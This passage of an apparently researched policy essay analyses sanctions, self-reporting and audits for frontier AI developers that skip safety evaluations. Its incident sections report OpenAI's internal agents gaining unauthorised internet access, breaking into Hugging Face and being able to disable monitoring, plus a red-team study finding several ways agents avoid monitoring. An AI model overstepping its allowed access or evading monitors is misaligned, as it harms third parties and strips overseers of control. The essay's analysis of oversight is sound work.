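| Slowed to half the safe speed | 60 percent | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.25 |

If the penalty is lost revenue, cheating remains the better choice whatever the rival does. Slowing a caught developer deters cheating at a detection rate of 60 percent, roughly the rate Bova and colleagues find best, but not at the 25 percent assumed in the invented example. Stopping a caught developer completely can deter cheating at 25 percent if its rival already complies, but a developer whose rival is cheating still does better by cheating too.

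Reaching 60 percent would also depend on how the government pays private regulators. In the same model, regulators who earn money only by catching unsafe companies stop investing in good tests once companies behave. The companies then go back to cheating. Paying regulators all the time, and taking the payment back if they miss a breach, works better.

These simple models assume that companies imitate whichever strategy has done best, which fits a large industry better than a handful of frontier developers. Han and colleagues also warn that when disaster is unlikely, forcing everyone to slow down can leave society worse off. But the difference between losing revenue and losing speed comes from the size of the prize compared with the earnings along the way, not from the assumption of imitation.

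Suppose the prize for winning an 18-month race is $100 billion, another invented figure. That averages about $1.3 billion a week, 13 times the $100 million that each early week is worth in the invented example. In Gan's model, a six-week head start would raise a developer's chance of winning against two equal rivals from 33.3 to 35.7 percent, which would be worth roughly $2.3 billion. A court that took only the $600 million would miss most of that gain. With a 25 percent chance of detection, the sanction would have to be about $9 billion to offset it.

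Even a perfect sanction for safety breaches would leave developers free to race in lawful ways. For example, the 25 percent safety minimum discussed above reduces the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model only from 75 to about 54 percent, because it leaves capability research unlimited. A common rule on research speed, with the same spending on safety, reduces that chance to 4 percent. Taking away the gain from skipped evaluations can make developers run them, but it can't slow the race much unless the rules also limit speed.

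### Sanctions that come too late

In the regulatory-markets model, the regulator catches a cheating company during the race, but courts are slower. In Gan's 18-month race, half of the progress comes in the last three months. If a regulator opened a case in month 6 and won it a year later, the race would be over.

Fudenberg and Koh show how delay weakens restraint even without a court. In one version of their model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys an AI system. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, where L is the length of the delay and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If g is one half, a six-month delay gives the cheater a lead of three months' work at full speed. The rival can respond only by racing too, which doesn't remove that lead. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint therefore lasts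 only if the delay is short enough.

A court order could hold the leader back by three months, which the rival in this model can't do. But the court must still have power over the leader when it issues the order. Bova and colleagues point out that governments may not understand a new capability until it is entrenched, and that by then it will probably be very hard to influence who controls the market. Besides becoming indispensable to government agencies, a developer could gain enough money or political influence from its AI to defeat the regulator.

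A developer that expects this will heavily discount the threat, and the usual multiplier won't correct for it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the six weeks turn into a permanent lead worth $1 trillion, which would also put the developer beyond any court's power to punish. The breach is then worth about $10.6 billion on average. The regulator can collect only in the other 99 percent of cases, and it catches one in four of those. To deter the breach, the sanction would have to be about $43 billion instead of $2.4 billion, and nearly all of the increase is due to the 1 percent chance of a permanent lead.

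Both the 1 percent and the $1 trillion are guesses, and a developer could reasonably think the chance was a thousand times smaller, in which case the extra $10 million hardly matters. But deterrence depends on what the developer itself believes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests treating the leading firms as rational actors who think that winning the race nearly amounts to deciding humanity's future. A fine several years later is a weak threat to a developer with that belief. An immediate suspension would be a much stronger one, because it could stop the lead from growing while the case went on.

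### When only one developer slows down

If every developer faces the same threat of a sanction, each can comply without expecting the others to gain much by cheating. But when a court punishes one developer, only that developer slows down. Judging by Gan's figures for a single cautious developer, this achieves little. If one of three developers cuts its research to the level under a common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

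The rivals may not slow down. In Gan's model, a small cut by one of three equal developers makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times the value each company would have without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work, the paper finds that a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. A court order might make such a commitment convincing, since the developer couldn't easily abandon it.

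According to the same paper, when there are many firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Making AGI less profitable might therefore not persuade anyone to leave the race.

The other reason concerns sanctions that take away money or compute. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A heavy fine or compute cap could therefore lead developers to spend less on safety if the industry has only a few leading firms.

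Models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same resources among more firms increases the risk. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn 2025) finds that adding players reduces recklessness. In that model, all players end up equally reckless, and only the most reckless one determines which levels of recklessness are possible. If this is right, a rule that covers every developer except the most reckless one may achieve almost nothing.

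Investigations can also change a race by revealing how far ahead each developer is. In the three-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 75 percent if the teams know one another's capabilities, because close rivals cut safety to overtake each other. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that openness makes restraint easier. The results probably differ because the teams in the first model choose their safety level once, whereas the firms in the second can watch each other and respond. Frontier developers compete for years, so the second model seems closer to their situation.

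### Foreign rivals

An American court can't hold back a Chinese developer the way it can an American one. It could ban the company's products from the American market, but the company could keep training models and selling them elsewhere. The strongest argument against harsh sanctions at home is that they would slow only the developers within the court's reach.

Two papers suggest how fear of losing the race could undermine enforcement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument with a formal model. A catastrophe would hurt both countries whoever caused it, so the shared harm cancels out when each compares moving first with waiting. In the model, a government that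 also treats coming second as an infinite loss will rationally dismantle safeguards to go faster. Such a government would be very unlikely to enforce a long ban against its own leading developer.

The conclusion depends heavily on treating defeat as infinitely bad, and it also requires that slowing down does little to reduce the shared danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, and prefers to pause when the risk is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Against racing to AGI* goes further and argues that international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the promised benefits of racing at much lower risk.

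For a skipped evaluation, the size of the lead matters more than the general argument about racing. If the nearest foreign rival is six months behind, an American developer won't lose its lead by running a six-week test. It might lose it by running several in a row, especially if each one also delayed the next model. A fine would help the foreign rival less than an order to stop research, as long as the developer could pay it without cutting its research budget. But a fine is the weaker deterrent in a short race, so a government worried about foreign competition has to give up some deterrence to protect its country's lead.

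### Sharing the prize beforehand

Developers could instead make winning less valuable before anyone has broken a rule. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

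If the winner gives away a share τ of its prize, and the companies consider that donation a fraction d as bad as a disaster, enmity falls from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

In the three-team example, promising half the prize to causes the companies value as much as their own profit (d = 0) reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 33 percent. If they value the causes less (d = 0.4), the chance falls only to 47 percent.

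Companies often have good reason to sign. In a typical two-company case, both expect to do better by promising the entire prize than by having no clause, as long as d is no more than 0.4. They gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. Most would also want to keep the clause after learning who was ahead, although the leader would prefer a weaker one. A leader that would have been fully safe anyway gains nothing from the clause.

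A windfall clause has a major advantage over disgorgement because it applies to the winner whether or not the winner broke a rule, so nobody has to detect a breach or estimate what six weeks were worth. But it doesn't punish cheating specifically, so a developer that skips an evaluation still keeps part of what it gains. In the version that Bova, Müller and Harack study, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a single foreign developer could block it.

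The clause also doesn't solve the problem of a winner too powerful to punish. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a huge windfall might disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. If the developer kept its promise, the clause would reduce the part of the gain that a late sanction can't take away. In the example with a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion lead, promising half of that trillion would reduce the sanction needed from about $43 billion to $23 billion.

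## How sanctions affect concealment and self-reporting

The six-week example assumes a fixed 25 percent chance of detection, but a developer can lower that chance by keeping its breach secret or resisting an investigation. If concealment lowers it to 10 percent, the developer saves 15 percent of the sanction on average, so concealment is worth more when the sanction is larger.

| Sanction if caught | What concealment saves on average | Profit from a hidden breach, before the cost of hiding it |
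|---|---|---|
| $42 million | $6.3 million | $595.8 million |
| $600 million (plain disgorgement) | $90 million | $540 million |
| $2.4 billion (gain times the multiplier) | $360 million | $360 million |
| $6 billion | $900 million | Nothing |

The $2.4 billion sanction therefore does not deter a developer that can hide the breach for less than $360 million. A bigger sanction still makes the breach less profitable, as the last column shows. But developers that break the rule anyway, perhaps because they underestimate the risk of detection, then have more reason to pay to hide it.

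Becker's approach suggests setting fines as high as possible and saving money on detection. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, shows that the highest possible fine is not necessarily best when offenders can spend money to avoid getting caught, because that spending is a cost too. With an untested AI model, the secrecy may do more harm than the spending, because a developer that hides a skipped evaluation also hides the problem from outside testers and customers who could have protected themselves.

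A separate penalty for concealment could remove the financial incentive to hide a breach. For example, hiding a breach might cut the chance of being penalized from 25 percent to 10 percent. If a court charged $2.4 billion for the breach and another $3.6 billion for hiding it, the expected penalty would be $600 million whether or not the developer hid the breach. The prosecutor would have to prove the concealment, though, which is easier when someone has falsified a record than when no record exists.

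### Not looking for danger

A developer that never runs an evaluation avoids creating a record of an alarming result that a regulator might find, and it may honestly not know that its model is dangerous. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a related problem in which making sellers disclose any test results they have can lead them to stop testing. Without that rule, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, which gives the seller a reason to test and publish.

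The incentive depends on what the law punishes. If, as assumed earlier, a model has a 10 percent chance of failing and a failure means ten more weeks of work on safeguards, testing costs the developer $600 million in delay, plus an average of $100 million for the possible extra work.

| What the law punishes | What a developer interested only in profit does | Sanction needed at 25 percent detection |
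|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model it knows has failed | Doesn't test | No sanction works, because it doesn't know |
| Releasing a model that would have failed, whether or not it knew | Doesn't test, unless the sanction is enormous | $28 billion |
| Misreporting a result | Doesn't test, and truthfully reports that it didn't | No sanction makes it test |
| Skipping the test | Tests, but may then lie about a failure | $2.8 billion |

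The $28 billion figure is so high because an untested model breaks that rule only one time in ten. Punishing developers for skipping the test is much more practical, but it requires a second penalty for false reports. A developer whose model has failed the test can save ten weeks, worth $1 billion, by reporting a pass. A sanction of $4 billion is needed to deter that false report.

The $2.8 billion sanction also has a weakness, because it relies on an average 10 percent chance of failure and the developer may know more than the regulator. If its engineers already expect the model to fail, skipping the test saves 16 weeks, or $1.6 billion, for an expected sanction of only $700 million. A court could fix this by having the model tested afterwards and charging $2.4 billion if it passed and $6.4 billion if it failed. It could also presume a failure if the developer hadn't kept a copy. A developer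 that expected to fail would then face an expected sanction of $1.6 billion, equal to what it saved, so it would gain nothing by skipping the test.

None of this stops a developer from running a weak test that is unlikely to find anything. It also doesn't help when a developer can choose which tests to promise, as under SB 53, or when nobody has a good test. For example, OpenAI's answer to the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation involved an ability that it had no definitive way to measure.

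### A lower price for reporting

A regulator can also encourage self-reporting by reducing the sanction for offenders who report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add this option to the standard model of enforcement. Someone who has broken a rule can report it and pay a sum r with certainty, or stay silent and face a sanction s with probability p. A risk-neutral offender reports if r is no more than the expected sanction, ps.

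If offenders who confess pay a sanction r equal to ps, the probability of being caught times the full sanction, deterrence is unchanged because the average penalty for breaking the rule is the same either way. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who have confessed. Risk-averse offenders also benefit because they pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one.

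In the six-week example, a developer that stays silent has a 25 percent chance of paying $2.4 billion, for an expected cost of $600 million. A developer that reports should therefore pay just under $600 million, which is almost exactly its gain. Plain disgorgement deters too little when a developer pays only if caught, but it is about the right sanction for a developer that reports itself. The multiplier would apply only to developers that don't report. If the law allowed only disgorgement in either case, staying silent would cost just $150 million on average, and no developer would report if it had to pay more than that.

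The main benefit of self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell identify, cheaper enforcement, matters less in an industry with only a handful of companies to investigate. Speed matters more, because a regulator that learns of a skipped evaluation within days can have the AI model tested before much harm is done. Kaplow and Shavell's basic model leaves out this benefit. It might justify a bigger discount for self-reporting, but if the reduced penalty were $500 million, a developer could break the rule, report itself and keep $100 million of its gain.

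Concealment also weakens the incentive to self-report. If hiding the breach cuts the chance of detection to 10 percent, the expected cost of staying silent falls to $240 million plus the expense of hiding it. A developer that can hide the breach for less than $360 million won't pay $600 million to confess. The extra penalty for concealment would restore the incentive by raising the expected cost of hiding the breach back to $600 million.

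Some laws make failing to report a separate offence. Kaplow and Shavell list American examples covering releases of hazardous substances, unsafe products and hit-and-run driving. SB 53 also penalises failing to report a critical safety incident, but it caps the penalty at $1 million, far less than the sums in this example.

### When reporting costs the weights

The offer may fail completely if a developer that reports also loses its model. Suppose that deletion would cost the developer $1.3 billion, as in the earlier case where rebuilding takes ten weeks, and that a regulator would order deletion whether the developer confessed or got caught. Confessing would cost it $1.3 billion for certain. If it stays silent, it has a one-in-four chance of losing $1.3 billion and paying another $2.4 billion, an average loss of $925 million. The developer would therefore stay silent even if the regulator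 charged nothing for a confession.

With these sanctions, free confession is attractive only if deletion costs the developer less than $800 million. A regulator could promise to let developers that self-report keep their weights, but it can't sensibly make that promise for models that are too dangerous to keep, which are also the ones it most needs to hear about. Sealed storage would be a better offer than deletion because the developer could get the model back once it had adequate safeguards. The regulator could also waive the fine and compensate the developer for some of the loss, though paying a company that broke the rules would be hard to defend politically.

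OpenAI restricted one of its own models without a court order. In its July statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. By 25 July it had also stopped training and running that model and models derived from it, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. This is only weak evidence that a developer would give up a model to report a secret breach, because the attack was already public and OpenAI said it had never intended to release that model.

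### Evidence from cartels and polluters

Leniency's best-known success is against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has promised immunity from criminal charges to the first member that reports a cartel before an investigation begins. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), the economist Nathan Miller studied 20 years of American cartel cases. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he looked at how discoveries changed over time. If leniency works, discoveries should jump at first and then fall below their old level as fewer cartels form. He found this pattern and estimated that leniency lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59 percent and raised the detection rate by 62 percent. These estimates depend on his model and on a single policy change, so something else that happened around 1993 could account for part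 of the effect.

Laboratory experiments avoid that problem, though their participants are students playing for small stakes. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), pairs of participants repeatedly set prices and decided whether to form a cartel. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in those that formed. Leniency deterred more cartels, although the surviving ones were more stable. When participants could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

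Leniency for self-reporting should work less well for skipped evaluations than for cartels, unless an employee might report the developer. Each cartel member has to worry that another will confess first and take the only immunity on offer, but a developer acting alone has no such rival.

The EPA's 1995 Audit Policy is closer to the AI case because a single company can use it. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and meets several other conditions pays no penalty for the seriousness of the breach. If it found the violation some other way, the EPA reduces that penalty by 75 percent. The EPA can still collect the company's economic benefit from the violation. Kaplow and Shavell's model leads to a similar arrangement, in which companies that report give up their gain and only those that stay silent pay extra.

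The results have been mixed. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement, and concluded that the typical reported violation was relatively minor. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Leniency seems to supplement inspections but can't replace them. The policy is also better suited to companies that discover mistakes than to companies that break rules on purpose. A developer that deliberately skips an evaluation knows about the breach from the first day, so a 21-day reporting deadline would expire halfway through its six-week head start. The developer would need a reason to report before then.

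### The Hugging Face attack as a test of detection

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers some evidence of how quickly a developer, its victims and regulators notice a serious failure. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices unauthorised internet access by an agent |
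| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders handling it don't see the significance of the earlier signs |
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion by AI agents |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring flags unusual activity on its own network |
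| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

Accounts of who discovered the attack differ. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the intrusion itself, and OpenAI agrees. But OpenAI also said in its July statement that its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

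The technical report partly reconciles these accounts. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but only eight days after the break-in and three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and OpenAI did not at first connect the alert to the attack. The next day it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company, which confirmed that they matched its own investigation. Hugging Face therefore found the attack first, and OpenAI later found evidence of its own responsibility.

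This failure was also unusually easy to detect, because the victim was a technology company with its own security team. A skipped evaluation has no victim to report it. Even for losses of control, the public record is incomplete. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 such incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and they didn't necessarily break a rule, so the figures can't be used to calculate the probability of detection. But they suggest that a regulator relying on public disclosures would miss many incidents.

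State attorneys general reacted quickly once they knew. On 3 August, 15 of them, not including California's, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and asked it to stop this kind of cybersecurity test until it could show that it could run such tests safely. On 24 August, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into what his office called a "massive" data breach (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). He subpoenaed the company the same day, according to Gold's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

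California sued in November, 17 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the civil penalties would total $400,000. The profits claim could be worth far more, but California would have to connect the profits to the unsafe testing. The main model behind the attack was for internal use only, so it had no sales of its own.

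OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who pointed to the company's detailed technical reports and stronger safeguards. Attorney General Rob Bonta used some of OpenAI's later publications against it, including its admission that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Another developer might conclude that publishing less is safer.

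A promise of leniency would have to cover more than one government to change that. If California offered a discount to developers that reported themselves, the report could still help Alabama or Florida bring a case. A federal programme could bind the federal government and, if Congress chose, limit state penalties for the same breach. Congress would probably have to leave victims' claims alone, because reporting itself to a regulator shouldn't free a company from compensating the people it has harmed.

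### Employees who know

A developer can hide a skipped evaluation from outsiders much more easily than from its own staff. The people who would have run the test know they didn't, and others know when the model was released. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The protection doesn't cover every employee who might learn of a breach, and it can't guarantee that a whistleblower will find another job in a small industry.

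Rewards could make up for some of that risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14 percent in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that money encourages employees to report fraud.

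Such a reward also offsets some of the extra incentive to conceal. At 10 percent, an employee who exposed the breach in the six-week example would receive $240 million from a $2.4 billion sanction. Buying the silence of even a few people would be very expensive for the developer. Under SB 53's single $1 million penalty, the same percentage would yield $100,000, which might not make up for losing a job at a frontier developer.

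However, each week of delay adds $400 million to the sanction and $40 million to the reward, so an employee might let the breach grow before reporting it. The regulator could cap the reward or reduce it for anyone who waited without good reason. Rewards may also encourage weak accusations, which take time to investigate. As AI agents do more of the work, fewer people may know enough to report anything.

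### Outside assessors and safe harbours

Outside assessors working inside a company could find a breach that no one reports. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* says that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

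There is already some evidence that such access helps. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This kind of finding is particularly useful because a company can't report problems it doesn't look for.

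If assessors raised the detection probability from 25 to 75 percent, the sanction needed in the six-week example would fall from $2.4 billion to $800 million. The 75 percent is an illustration, and six people could easily miss something at a company running thousands of AI agents. Both companies entered these arrangements voluntarily. A developer planning to break a rule could refuse to admit assessors or limit what they see, unless the law required access.

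In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside audits. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more private information and relies less on what the developer tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit using current methods can therefore make concealment harder, but a clean report doesn't prove that a developer has hidden nothing.

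The same paper recommends legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers and auditors from liability if they act in good faith and follow established practices. An auditor who reported a skipped evaluation would have less reason to fear a lawsuit from the developer. The proposal would therefore increase the chance of detection, but it doesn't offer developers a lower penalty for reporting their own violations.

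A safe harbour for developers would need tighter conditions. It could require the developer to report the breach before any investigation began, give an independent tester full access and pay over the whole gain. In return, the regulator would waive the multiplier and let the developer keep its weights if the model passed the tests or the developer could make it safe. Brundage and colleagues want their safe harbours to avoid a "liability gap", and this one should avoid it too, because a developer that knew it could always confess and pay less than it had gained would have a reason to plan the breach and the confession together.

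## Choosing among the remedies, or preventing the breach instead

The best remedy depends on which rule the developer broke. The table applies the four remedies to the four hard cases described earlier, then compares their speed and side effects. "Money" means ordinary disgorgement, and the compute column assumes a cap on the chips a developer uses for capability research.

| Question | Money | Weight deletion | Deployment ban | Compute cap |
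|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gain does it remove if the developer skipped an evaluation? | Most of it, if a court can value six weeks | Far too much or almost nothing, depending on timing | Nearly all, week for week | Little; it delays the next model instead |
| If it left out a safeguard? | The time and money saved | The extra ability, along with a lawful model | The extra ability, until the developer adds the safeguard | Little |
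| If it used an unreleased model for research? | Some, but the value is very hard to prove | Little, because the successor and the lessons survive | Most, if the ban covers internal use | Most, if the cap is tight enough |
| If it published the weights? | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| How soon does it work? | After a judgment | After a judgment | Within days, if a regulator can suspend first | Over many months |
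| Can an inspector check it? | Easily | Not if someone hid a copy | Sales, yes; internal use, only from inside | Total compute, yes; research, with difficulty |
| Who else does it hurt? | Almost nobody | Customers, researchers and investigators | Customers, for a while | The public, if the developer cuts safety research |
| Does it slow a race? | Barely, if the race is short | Until the developer rebuilds | Yes, if it covers internal use | Yes, unless rivals get the chips |
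| Does it encourage concealment? | Yes, but a discount for reporting helps | More than the others | As much as a fine of equal cost | As much as a fine of equal cost |

When a developer skips an evaluation to release a model sooner, a temporary ban on the model works better than a monetary remedy because the court doesn't have to decide how much a week on the market is worth. If a week is worth about the same early or late, a ban as long as the time gained removes the benefit. A monetary remedy is better when customers depend on the model or when the model is nearly obsolete.

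The compute cap looks well suited to unlawful research but works slowly. On Gan's figures, a cap of 39 percent takes the full 18 months to produce a six-week delay. Banning the internal use of one model can cancel the same gain in six weeks if the developer is still building the successor.

A 24-week ban costing $2.4 billion encourages concealment as much as a fine of that size does. Deletion is worse because it is all or nothing, so a regulator can't easily reduce it for a developer that confesses, as it can by shortening a ban.

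None of the four remedies works against published weights, so for that breach a regulator would have to rely on the harm-based penalty suggested earlier.

### A graded scale

A regulator could combine these remedies and make them harsher for more serious breaches. The scale below uses the figures from the invented example.

| Breach | Order | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Routine document a few days late | A chance to correct it, then a small fixed fine | Small |
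| Skipped evaluation that the developer reports; the model then passes | Off the market during the evaluation; no fine | Equal to its gain |
| The same, but the regulator discovers it | Six weeks off the market and a $1.8 billion fine | $2.4 billion |
| The regulator discovers it, and the model fails and needs ten weeks of safeguards | Sixteen weeks off the market and a $4.8 billion fine | $6.4 billion |
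| Deliberate breach with a model that no safeguard can make safe | Deletion and a fine | The model's remaining value, plus the fine |

The first step resembles one in the FRONTIER Act. According to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Representative Trahan's office, a developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional emergency order, unless the danger was too imminent.

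The second step needs no fine because the delayed evaluation takes away the gain. Suppose the developer reports after two weeks of sales and then withdraws the model for six weeks. It gained two weeks of sales when it should have been waiting, but it loses two weeks later because the model returns at the end of week eight instead of week six. In the third and fourth steps, the fine is the full sanction minus the cost of the time off the market, so the developer isn't penalized twice for the same weeks.

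Deletion belongs at the top for the reasons given earlier. An honest developer with an equally dangerous model should also have to stop using it, but a regulator could allow the weights to be kept in sealed storage while that developer looks for a safeguard. A developer that deliberately broke the rule has given the regulator reason not to trust it with the weights.

### A reason to stop partway

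Stigler's point about marginal deterrence also applies here. A developer that has already broken the rule should still lose by continuing, but under the scale above it doesn't. A developer that reports gives up exactly what it has gained, whether it reports after one week or six, and one that stays silent gives up the same amount on average, so neither has a financial reason to stop early.

The 50 percent margin for error suggested earlier would create one. With that margin, staying silent costs the developer 1.5 times its gain on average, so a regulator can charge late reporters somewhat more than early ones. It might take 1.0 times the gain after one week, which would leave the developer even, 1.2 times after three weeks, for a loss of $60 million, and 1.4 times after six, for a loss of $240 million. Stopping sooner would always be cheaper. The charge can't exceed 1.5 times the gain, or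 a late reporter would do better to stay silent.

The incentive disappears once the developer has nothing more to lose. The start-up with $500 million in assets, discussed earlier, makes $100 million a week from the breach and adds $400 million a week to the sanction, so in less than two weeks it owes everything it has. A developer that expects to lose its model is in a similar position, and may as well use the model to train a successor before the order arrives. The regulator therefore has to keep a further sanction in reserve for that conduct, such as a suspended order cutting off new chips or personal liability for executives.

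### Legal limits on severity

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The money was lawful, he was taking it abroad to repay a debt, and his failure to report it had deprived the government only of information.

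A developer whose model later passed the skipped evaluation would rely on that case, since its offence also left the government without information. But the developer made $600 million from its breach, while Bajakajian gained nothing by staying silent. The Court also said that judges should respect a legislature's view of how serious an offence is. A sanction of four times the gain would therefore be easier to defend if the legislature set it by statute, explaining that three in four breaches go unpunished, than if a judge chose the multiplier.

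The Excessive Fines Clause also binds the states, as the Supreme Court held in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). It covers payments made to the government as punishment, so the $1.8 billion fine is the part of the combined sanction most open to challenge. A developer would probably have to contest a ban or a deletion order on other grounds, such as due process. In 1989 the Court left open whether the clause protects companies at all, and it doesn't appear to have settled the question since.

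European law limits severity more directly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits penalties that are disproportionate to the offence, and Article 101 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of a breach. The Act also caps fines at 3 percent of turnover, so the Commission could impose the full $2.4 billion only on a developer with turnover of at least $80 billion. In antitrust cases, however, the Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines allow it to raise a fine above the company's improper gains where it can estimate them.

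Proportionality also requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that works. It would have to consider a safeguard, a temporary withdrawal and perhaps sealed storage before making a developer destroy a model.

### The case for prevention

Every sanction on the scale comes after the breach. Steven Shavell's 1984 article *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares making people pay for harm they have caused with making them take precautions beforehand, and identifies four considerations for choosing between them. Liability works better when private parties know more about their risks than officials do. It is also cheaper to administer, because courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed the responsible party's assets, or when that party might never be sued. Shavell concludes that the best policy often uses both.

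Frontier AI developers know their models far better than any agency does, which favours liability. But they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or may escape punishment, and both possibilities favour regulation, very strongly if the harm could be a trillion-dollar disaster. A fine for skipping an evaluation avoids part of the problem because it can be imposed before an accident. The regulator still has to discover the breach, though, and the developer has to have the money. By the time the fine is imposed, the model may have done something that money can't undo.

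Members of Congress have proposed both approaches. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat put forward a draft bill to make suing AI developers easier on the same day that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee announced a framework for catastrophic risks. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding government standards and more examination of models before developers deploy them, "both internally and externally".

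**Approval before release** makes an unapproved release very easy to detect, because anyone can see that a model is on sale and the regulator knows whether it gave permission. The detection probability is therefore close to 100 percent, and a sanction of about $600 million would be enough in the six-week example. Internal use stays as hard to detect as before. A developer can also obtain approval dishonestly. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US aviation regulator about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. That system played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

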